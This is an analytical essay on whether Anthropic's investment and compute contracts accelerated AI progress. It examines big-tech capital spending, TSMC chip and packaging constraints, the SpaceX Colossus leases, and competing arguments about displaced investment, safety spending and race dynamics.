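Fitzgerald's figures imply that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent about $250 billion on buildings and equipment in 2024, or an average of $63 billion a quarter. In the third quarter of 2025 they spent $114 billion. Anthropic's revenue that quarter was only $1.4 billion. Anthropic's example may have encouraged some of this spending, and Amazon was already building a large cluster for the company, but Anthropic's orders were far too small to explain an increase of more than $50 billion a quarter.

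The four companies' quarterly spending then rose by another $96 billion by the third quarter of 2026, while Anthropic grew very fast. A rough calculation puts an upper limit on how much of that increase could have come from the compute Anthropic was using. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic was paying $40 billion a year for compute. If its suppliers spent 61 cents to provide each dollar of compute, as Amazon's cloud business does, and spent all of that on servers that last six years, the servers would have cost about $145 billion to buy (40 × 0.61 × 6). The four companies spent more than $515 billion in the first nine months of 2026 alone, and some of Anthropic's servers belonged to other suppliers or were already running in earlier years.

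The true figure could be higher or lower. Part of the suppliers' cost is electricity, which lowers the figure, but data centre buildings last much longer than six years, which raises it. The calculation also leaves out data centres that Amazon and Google had started building for Anthropic but not finished. Still, even if nobody would have built any of this capacity without Anthropic, most of the boom must have had other causes.

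Several other events pushed spending up in the same years. The release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022 started the race to build chatbots. Meta began giving away its Llama models in 2023, which put pressure on companies that charged for theirs. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, and American politicians and executives increasingly described AI as a contest with China. Any of these could have led Google or Microsoft to raise its budget while Anthropic was also growing.

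Timing can rule out some claims, such as that Anthropic's orders started the boom. It cannot easily separate Anthropic's effect on rivals from these other influences, because companies plan data centres years ahead and several developers often release models within weeks of one another. Internal budget papers in which OpenAI or Google asked for more compute because of a Claude release would be much better evidence.

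Anthropic's signed contracts will increase its share of the industry's spending over the next few years. About half of its roughly $900 billion in commitments is due before the end of 2030, or about $106 billion a year. That is about 15% of what the four largest spenders planned to spend in 2026, or 11% of the $1 trillion that Fitzgerald expects for 2027. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google alone equal 13% of the $924 billion that Google had promised its own suppliers by the end of September. Other developers would have taken some of this capacity if Anthropic had not ordered it. Either side can cancel the SpaceXAI contracts from early 2027.

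## Does more money buy more computing power when chips are scarce?

More money buys more compute, but not in proportion. When factories can't make more chips, extra money raises prices and changes who gets the chips. Much of what Anthropic spent in 2026 probably had that effect, because TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, could not keep up with demand. Contracts for 2028 and later are more likely to add compute, since suppliers still have time to expand capacity.

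### How much extra demand becomes extra compute

The answer depends on how strongly sellers and buyers respond to price. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which sellers raise output when the price rises by 1%. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%, written here as a positive number.

Suppose buyers want D% more compute at today's price. The price rises by P%, until the extra output matches the extra demand that remains:

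**supply elasticity × P = D − demand elasticity × P**

Solving for P shows what part of the extra demand becomes extra compute:

**supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)**

The table applies this to a 10% rise in demand. The elasticities are illustrations, not estimates for AI chips.

| | Output hard to raise | Output easy to raise |
|---|---|---|
| Supply elasticity | 0.2 | 3.2 |
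| Demand elasticity | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Part of the extra demand that becomes compute | 20% | 80% |
| Rise in price | 10% | 2.5% |
| Rise in compute | 2% | 8% |
| Rise in spending | 12.2% | 10.7% |

Spending rises by a similar amount in both cases, but compute rises four times as much when output is easy to raise. Suppose Anthropic's presence adds $5.0 billion a quarter to the industry's spending on compute. At the old prices, the extra compute would be worth about $0.8 billion if output is hard to raise and $3.7 billion if it is easy. The rest of the money goes to higher prices, which rival developers and ordinary businesses pay as well as Anthropic.

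The formula assumes that prices rise until nobody is left waiting, but TSMC doesn't quite work like that. Its chairman, C.C. Wei, said it does not "play favorites" among customers while capacity is tight, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs*. If TSMC holds its prices down and makes customers wait, a new order lengthens the queue but doesn't increase output until new factories open.

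### What was in short supply

TSMC's factories seem to have been the tightest limit on computing power at the start of 2026. The company's managers told investors in January that the main bottleneck for AI was TSMC's own supply of wafers, the silicon discs that factories cut into chips, rather than electricity, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. TSMC had already described both chip production and packaging as very tight the previous October, according to VectorShift's summary of the call.

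A chip factory takes two to three years to build, according to techsoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*. Developing a new generation of chips and bringing it to high-volume production takes more than five years, Wei said on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Factories that opened in 2026 were therefore under construction by 2023 or 2024, when Anthropic was far too small to have influenced the decision to build them.

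TSMC could increase supply a little in the meantime. It was converting machines from an older generation of chips to a newer one, and in July it raised its 2026 budget for factories and equipment to between $60 billion and $64 billion. But its total capacity has historically grown by only a mid to high single-digit percentage a year, as 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, reported. TSMC also said that chipmaking equipment was scarce and that it expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026.

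TSMC's revenue in dollars was 41% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026). Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft rose 84% over the same period. This gap could mean that chips and other parts were getting more expensive on their way to the data centre. It is weak evidence, though, because the four companies also buy land, buildings and power equipment, and TSMC also makes chips for phones.

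Packaging joins a processor to its memory, and TSMC does much of this work too. It planned to spend 10% to 20% of its 2026 budget, or roughly $6 billion to $13 billion, on packaging, testing and a few related activities. Packaging was still in short supply in July, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*.

Another constraint is high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that sit close enough to an AI processor to feed it data quickly. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of it. They can make more by producing less ordinary memory, so AI developers can get more while less is left for phones and laptops. Wei said in July that rising component prices were hurting consumer products, which fits this explanation, although he did not single out memory. Compute for AI can therefore grow faster than the chip industry's total output, but only while other buyers give up some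 of their supply.

Electricity also takes years to arrange. TSMC's managers said in January that the large cloud companies had planned their power supply five or six years earlier. By October TSMC was more concerned and had sent teams to the United States to check that its customers would have enough power and finished data centres to use the chips. It concluded that demand would still exceed supply.

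Anthropic had contracted for 15 gigawatts of compute by October 2026, with 5.9 to 9.6 gigawatts tied to specific sites, according to Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026). About 2.5 gigawatts will come from gas generators at the data centres, which can avoid some of the wait for a large grid connection. Anthropic also paid $3.4 billion for commitments to supply 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators, or about $2 million per megawatt. The rest of the power will come from the grid, partly from new gas plants and partly from existing plants running for more hours.

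In July 2026 Anthropic leased about 401 megawatts at a campus in Kentucky from the data centre company TeraWulf. According to Cape Fear Advisors, TeraWulf expects to deliver it between late 2027 and early 2028, around a year and a half after signing. Building a chip factory takes longer, so a developer can have a finished data centre and still be waiting for chips.

### How a contract becomes a data centre

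Supply is much more elastic over five years than over one, partly because of long contracts. A builder that borrows to build a data centre has to persuade lenders that someone will pay rent for long enough to cover the debt. TeraWulf's lease, for example, runs for 20 years. If the builder is too new for lenders to trust, a bank can help. Forkast described a $1.3 billion letter of credit from J.P. Morgan that supports an arrangement between Anthropic and Volta, a seven-month-old start-up.

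The signal then has to reach the chip factories. Amazon or Google orders more chips because it has signed a deal with Anthropic, and TSMC sees the larger order. TSMC also talks directly to its "customers' customers", mainly cloud companies, and makes its own forecast before committing to a factory. In July it said it would invest another $100 billion in Arizona, on top of 13 factories planned in Taiwan. Wei said the Arizona schedule would depend on the market.

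TSMC expands capacity cautiously, which limits how much any one contract increases chip production. If Anthropic had disappeared in early 2026, TSMC would still have had more orders than it could fill that year and the next, so it would have made almost as many chips. It might have planned less capacity for 2029, because Anthropic's commitments and sales growth are part of why TSMC expects the AI boom to last.

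Anthropic was slow to send that signal. Dario Amodei told a developer conference that the company's revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026, when it had planned for tenfold growth, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). A company that underestimates its needs by that much has to find capacity that others have already built or ordered.

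### Which deals paid for something new?

Delivery dates help separate new capacity from old. If a supplier delivers computing capacity sooner than anyone could have built the data centre and made the chips, at least some of it was already in place or on its way.

| Supplier | Capacity | Delivery | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Up to 5 gigawatts | Nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of 2026, the rest later | Early part already under way, later part mostly new |
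| Google and Broadcom | About 5 gigawatts | From 2027 | Mostly new data centres, with chips from a limited supply |
| SpaceX | More than 300 megawatts at first | Within a month | Existing |

The sizes and dates come from Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, an announcement of May 2026.

Amazon promised the first gigawatt by the end of the year, only about eight months away, so it must already have ordered most of the chips and had the buildings well advanced. It could have rented that capacity to other cloud customers, who were waiting for it. Some of it may nevertheless exist because of Anthropic, since Amazon had built Project Rainier for the company and could reasonably expect further orders. The remaining 4 gigawatts are a better example of new supply, because Amazon can plan sites and order chips knowing it has a customer.

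Google's agreement seems to rely even more on new capacity, at least for buildings. The separate company that buys TPUs and leases them to Anthropic will place them in data centres in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana, according to Augment. But Google's own researchers were short of TPUs, so unless the deal leads TSMC to make more, it moves chips from Google or its other customers to Anthropic.

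The size of the Google deal is uncertain. InterCapital's figure is about 3.5 gigawatts between 2027 and 2031, and Anthropic's is 5. The lower figure may leave out capacity that Google supplies through its own cloud.

Even a signed contract does not guarantee chips. Anthropic warns in its registration statement that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Partly for that reason, it has begun leasing equipment in data centres that other companies set up and manage for it, through a programme called Anthropic Direct. It expects to pay $125.2 billion over the five-year leases. The programme should add buildings and power, but the chips still have to come from the same factories.

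### Colossus 1

The clearest example of a transfer is Colossus 1, the data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that xAI built for Grok. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use the whole site, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip most developers use for AI. Anthropic's announcement called this "new capacity", but it was new only to Anthropic, because the chips were already in Memphis.

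The deal probably took little computing power from Grok at first. SpaceX, which owns xAI, told investors that the deal would earn money from capacity it was not using, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relayed Bloomberg's explanation that SpaceX's engineers had struggled to make Colossus 1 work for their own models. Signals took too long to travel to two other campuses more than 10 miles away, the network equipment was ageing, and the site mixed several generations of Nvidia chips. SpaceX was training its next model, Grok 5, at the newer Colossus 2, according to its prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026).

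Someone else would probably have rented at least part of Colossus 1. SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the capacity Anthropic used "would easily be redeployed to other customers" (Cape Fear Advisors 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*). SpaceX had a reason to say this, since it was arguing that its business did not depend on Anthropic. But other tenants did exist, such as the AI start-up Reflection AI, which agreed in June to pay SpaceX $150 million a month through 2029 (Constantin 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*). That is 12% of the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic had agreed to pay, so SpaceX might have needed several such tenants to fill the space.

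If finding them would have taken six months, Anthropic's deal put 220,000 GPUs to work that much sooner, without adding any chips. The gain would be smaller if SpaceX would have fixed the site's problems and used it for Grok in the meantime.

The deal then grew beyond Colossus 1, and by June it covered about 325,000 GPUs across both Colossus sites, at roughly $3,850 per GPU per month ($1.25 billion a month divided by 325,000). By October Anthropic had agreed to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered all the capacity, which it expected in December. At the June price that would rent about 800,000 GPUs, though the real number is probably lower because newer chips cost more to rent. Even so, SpaceX was clearly supplying chips that it had still been installing in the spring. 凤凰网 reported that Musk was aiming for more than a million GPUs by the end of the year.

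There are signs that xAI would have used some of these later chips itself. By late November SpaceX was making more than half its money by renting compute to Anthropic and Google, and Musk had sidelined projects such as Grok Imagine, which generates images, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*. Musk also warned that renting out compute might be more profitable than developing new AI. In May the capacity had been spare, but by November renting it out seems to have held back some of xAI's own work.

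The rent may also pay for more data centres. At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay SpaceX, which owns one of its rivals, about $37 billion a year, and SpaceX could spend that on chips for Grok or for other tenants. The agreements are poor security for a builder's loan because they have a 90-day notice period. Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short term, presumably so that it could take the chips back.

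### Do TPUs and Trainium add to Nvidia's supply?

Unlike most leading developers, Anthropic runs its models on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium as well as on Nvidia's GPUs. AMD is due to supply another 2 gigawatts of its MI450 chips, according to Forkast. Using several suppliers does not necessarily mean that Anthropic opened up sources of compute that Nvidia's customers were not using.

But these chips mostly come from TSMC. According to 郑, Wei said in October that almost every AI company works with TSMC. TPUs and Trainium also need advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. When TSMC is short of wafers, using more for Trainium leaves fewer for Nvidia chips, unless TSMC takes the extra wafers from phone makers. That shift seems slow, since phones supplied 22% of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 21% in the third.

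Anthropic can get more compute for each dollar by avoiding Nvidia, which charges far more for its chips than they cost to make. But the saving does not increase the supply of wafers, so in a shortage Anthropic's extra chips leave fewer for other buyers.

Using different types of chips can sometimes make more computing power available. TSMC's managers said in July that competitors' packaging methods, such as EMIB-T, would help TSMC sell more wafers, because packaging was limiting chip production. A chip designed for a different packaging method can therefore add to the total supply, whoever designs it. Forlini reported that Anthropic also spent years on software that assigns each job to a suitable type of chip. This lets Anthropic use machines that other developers would find hard to use.

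Trainium probably added most to the total supply of computing power in its early years, when Amazon would have had less use for the chips without Anthropic. Since at least October 2025, when wafers and packaging were both scarce, a large order for Trainium has been more likely to take production away from Nvidia, and so from developers such as OpenAI and Meta that buy Nvidia's chips.

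## What follows for the claim that Anthropic sped up AI?

Some people argue that Anthropic did little harm, and may have done some good, because its investors' money would have built AI anyway. Others argue that adding another strong competitor sped up the race, whatever the investors would have done instead. The evidence suggests that most of the money would probably not have reached another frontier developer, which weakens the first argument and gives the second some support. It can't prove the second, because the pace of AI also depends on researchers, rivals' reactions and how well each company uses its compute.

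| Argument | What must be true of the money | What else must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic taxes AI investment to pay for safety | Much of it would have gone to less careful developers | Anthropic spends far more of it on safety, and safety research works |
| Anthropic is only a middleman | Nearly all of it would have funded AI anyway | Its researchers would have done similar work elsewhere |
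| Anthropic sped up AI | Some of it was new to the field, or rivals spent more in response | Extra money or rivalry brings stronger AI sooner |
| A careful developer should be at the frontier | Others would have got there about as soon | Its presence makes AI safer |

### A tax that pays for safety

The tax argument comes from an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *Amazon to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic*. One participant thought the deal made Anthropic's creation look worse for the world, because Amazon cares mostly about profit. Another disagreed, arguing that without Anthropic, Amazon would have put billions into a company indifferent to alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. This commenter argued that Anthropic in effect taxes investors' interest in AI and spends the proceeds on alignment, and gave 50% as a rough order of magnitude for the tax.

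Suppose that rate is right, so half of Amazon's first $4 billion paid for safety and half for more capable models. If 19% of the money would otherwise have gone to other frontier AI work, spending on capabilities would still have risen, before anyone else responded:

**4 × (1 − 0.5) − 4 × 0.19 = $1.2 billion**

Safety would have gained $2 billion, a large sum. But the tax reduces capabilities spending only if the displacement share is larger than the share Anthropic spends on capabilities. The displacement share must therefore exceed 50% here, or 90% if the tax is only 10%. It must be higher still if rivals would have spent some of the money on safety. Even funds that also owned shares in a rival would probably have moved only about 30% of their Anthropic money to a rival.

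The commenter offered no accounts to support the 50% figure, and investors may push the rate down. In *Amazon to invest $4 billion in Anthropic*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant worried that Amazon's stake and its control of Anthropic's cloud service would add to the pressure to commercialise. Anthropic had said that its governance was unchanged and that it would still be overseen by its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to protect its mission. Mowshowitz found that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so it is a limited safeguard if they also come to put growth first.

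The commenter who proposed the tax also acknowledged that the argument fails if effective altruists supplied all the money, because it would then be fairer to compare Anthropic with the best charitable use of the same sum. Effective altruists did supply much of Anthropic's funding in 2021 and 2022.

### Would another lab have been there to fund?

Someone in the same Effective Altruism Forum discussion replied that without Anthropic, probably no start-up indifferent to safety would have come close to competing with OpenAI, and Amazon would have had "no external target" for its billions. The commenter argued that Anthropic's founders had been largely responsible for OpenAI's success in scaling up its GPT models, and that few other people had that experience.

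Another participant asked why a new company couldn't hire such people from the top labs. A further reply named xAI and Inflection as alternatives, but added that they arguably started only because Anthropic's split from OpenAI had intensified the race. That addition undermines the tax argument. If these companies started only because of Anthropic, then without Anthropic they would not have been there to take Amazon's money.

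Others thought that ChatGPT would have led to xAI and Inflection anyway. Inflection, at least, did not need ChatGPT, since it was already raising money months before ChatGPT came out. The participants disagreed partly because one was imagining that Anthropic had refused Amazon's investment, while others were imagining that Anthropic had never existed.

The reply that Amazon had nowhere else to put the money is mostly right for 2023 under either counterfactual, because the other start-ups were small and OpenAI was tied to Microsoft. By 2026 that reply no longer holds, because Amazon was also investing in OpenAI.

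### Anthropic as a middleman

A commenter replying to Samin in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a series of posts critical of Anthropic, offers a broader defence. If Anthropic had never existed, the commenter argues, investors would still have paid for AI research and researchers would still have done it for money. Anthropic was "just the middleman", and without it OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta would have done the work. On this view, a careful company can direct some of the work toward safety, even though no single company can stop it.

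This argument needs a displacement share close to 100%, and none of Anthropic's main investor groups comes near that. The argument may apply better to Anthropic's customers, many of whom could quickly switch to a rival's model.

The argument that Anthropic did not speed up AI also requires that its researchers would have done the same work elsewhere. Samin writes that dozens of people work on capabilities at Anthropic because they believe it helps to have Anthropic at the frontier, and would not do such work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. If that is right, Anthropic attracted labour as well as money that its rivals could not have had. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) reports roughly 2,500 employees in late 2025, so dozens is a small share, though a few early researchers can matter more than hundreds of later recruits. The founders, by contrast, were already building large models at OpenAI and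 might have stayed.

The middleman argument also assumes that the remaining companies would have lobbied harder against regulation. Samin doubts that Anthropic is much better, and says it lobbied against rules requiring safety policies. In reply, one writer distinguished between requiring every developer to have a safety policy, which they supported, and setting the details in law while the science is still changing.

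Another defence in the discussion is that Anthropic increases safety spending by a much larger proportion than capabilities spending. If the world spends $0.1 billion on AI safety and $200 billion on capabilities, a company that adds $0.9 billion to safety and $10 billion to capabilities makes safety spending ten times larger and capabilities spending only 5% larger. The dollar figures are rough, but the proportions would favour Anthropic even if every dollar it received were new to AI.

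The main objection is that more funding may not produce progress on alignment. One critic notes that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute worked on the problem for 22 years, with about a dozen strong researchers for much of that time, and made little progress. On this view, each insight depends on an earlier one, so more researchers can't find them all at once, and most alignment researchers have no plan to stop their results from helping capabilities. The reply is that 22 years of failure by a small group shows that alignment is hard but doesn't show that it is hopeless. This dispute is about what safety research can achieve, so evidence about where investors would otherwise have put their money can't settle it.

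### The charge of acceleration

Samin argues that Anthropic's part in the race makes a fatal disaster both more likely and sooner. The timing depends partly on money, and the likelihood depends on how safe Anthropic's models are compared with the models that would have taken their place.

Remmelt Ellen, another critic, argues that Anthropic's founders acted as accelerationists from the start, whatever their intentions. Ellen points partly to their work scaling up GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI. That work may have sped up AI a great deal, but it came before Anthropic existed, so different funding for Anthropic could not have prevented it. Ellen also argues that Anthropic competed on capabilities and gave rivals something to match, for example by releasing a version of Claude in 2023 that could read far longer documents than ChatGPT.

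A rival might copy an Anthropic product even if all the money behind it would otherwise have gone to that rival. So if most of Anthropic's capital would otherwise have funded other frontier developers, the claim that Anthropic sped up AI is weaker but not refuted. Rivalry could still have sped up AI, and models of research races differ on how large that effect is.

The effect of money alone is easier to put on a scale. The training compute of leading models has been growing about fivefold a year. If new money raises it by a fixed percentage, each later level arrives early by:

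**365 × ln(1 + increase) / ln(yearly growth) days**

| Increase in training compute | Days gained if compute grows fivefold a year | Days gained if it only doubles each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 50 |
| 25% | 51 | 118 |
| 50% | 92 | 214 |

Anthropic's compute commitments to the end of 2030 average about 11% of what the four largest technology companies may spend in 2027, and others would have used some of that capacity if Anthropic had not. The top row therefore probably gives the best estimate of the direct effect, a speedup of weeks. Someone who thinks Anthropic brought advanced AI forward by years has to rely on rivalry, research ideas or the reassurance its revenue gave investors. The same money would matter more if the field were moving more slowly, as the last column shows.

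### Why equal money need not mean equal progress

These calculations assume that a dollar has the same effect whichever developer spends it. Suppose instead that an investor moves $1 billion from developer A to developer B, which spends more on safety but also gets twice as much out of its compute.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Money received ($ million) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Spent on safety ($ million) | 50 | 300 |
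| Spent on capabilities ($ million) | 950 | 700 |
| Efficiency, with A as 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Progress, measured in A's dollars ($ million) | 950 | 1,400 |

The displacement share is 100%, so total spending is unchanged, but progress on capabilities rises by 47%. Safety spending also rises, so the tax argument and the claim of acceleration are both right about this investment. B would need to be only 1.36 times as efficient as A (950 divided by 700) to match A's progress on capabilities despite B's larger safety budget. If B were half as efficient as A, the same transfer would slow capabilities sharply.

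Real developers do differ this much. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release date and developer. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek got about 2.3 times as much out of each unit of compute and Microsoft about 60 times. Microsoft's typical model would therefore perform as well as a typical DeepSeek model trained with about 26 times as much compute. Even within one company, efficiency varied about 41-fold between the best and worst tenths of models.

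However, the largest gaps are mostly among small models. Among the best models, compute explained 80% to 90% of performance. The estimates imply an efficiency of about 9 for Anthropic and 10 for OpenAI on the same scale, but the margins of error are far too wide to rank them. The compute figures for their models were also outsiders' guesses, and the study left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. There is no good evidence that either company would have made better use of money that moved between them before 2025.

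Progress also depends on how concentrated the funding is. In a regression by Mertens and colleagues, doubling a model's training compute raises a score of 50% to about 56%. A single developer with $2 billion can therefore train a better model than either of two equally efficient developers with $1 billion each. Moving money from OpenAI to Anthropic could slow improvement in the leading model a little, unless the two companies' rivalry or their different ideas made up for it.

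More recently, Anthropic told investors that its compute efficiency had improved more than fourfold, and Dubach reports that it claims to earn 2.1 times as much revenue per dollar of compute as its largest rival. Neither figure compares how much two companies' research achieves with the same chips. But a company with higher revenue can buy more compute later, so moving a dollar of investment to the company that earns more from its compute may add more to AI spending over several years than it does at first.

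### Anthropic's own case

Anthropic calls its position a "calculated bet", saying that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. Kouteiheika, a Hacker News commenter, quoted this passage to criticise it. Dubach sets out the rest of the case, which is that being at the frontier helps Anthropic hire the best alignment researchers and makes governments listen to it, and that rivals can see its safety practices are compatible with a successful business and may copy them.

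In 2022, Dario Amodei gave a further reason to build such models: some safety problems can be studied only in models near the state of the art. According to *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, he also said then that Anthropic should not race ahead, build bigger models than others or add to the hype. A company that kept to those limits could do useful safety research while giving its rivals little reason to hurry.

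The strongest version of this case can hold even if the displacement share is low. Anthropic could have added new money to AI and brought it forward by some weeks, and still have been worth founding if it made the outcome much safer. But the case assumes that others would have reached the frontier fairly soon without Anthropic, and the claim that AI is coming "regardless" doesn't specify when. If the world would have had several more years to prepare without Anthropic, the company's safety work would have to be worth more than those years.

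Whether rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices is also uncertain. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published safety frameworks that resemble Anthropic's, but Dubach points out that all three companies faced similar pressure from regulators and may have arrived at them separately. Dubach suggests comparing how fast safety practices and capabilities spread, and judged in May 2026 that capabilities were spreading faster.

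Dubach also argues that the early investors were comparing Anthropic with a world that had no safety-focused frontier developer, and that this comparison no longer applies because Anthropic is now that developer. A defence of the $124 million raised in 2021 therefore does not automatically justify the $65 billion raised in May 2026. Anthropic can answer that its original purpose needs ever more money because staying at the frontier keeps getting more expensive, but that answer would justify almost any sum for as long as rivals keep spending.

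Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's registration statement makes the claim that Anthropic sped up AI harder to dismiss. On his reading, Anthropic will not slow frontier AI development on its own and wants any limits to apply across the industry. Its core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if that plan fails. If the plan works, Anthropic's effect on the pace of AI could become much larger than its share of the industry's spending would suggest.
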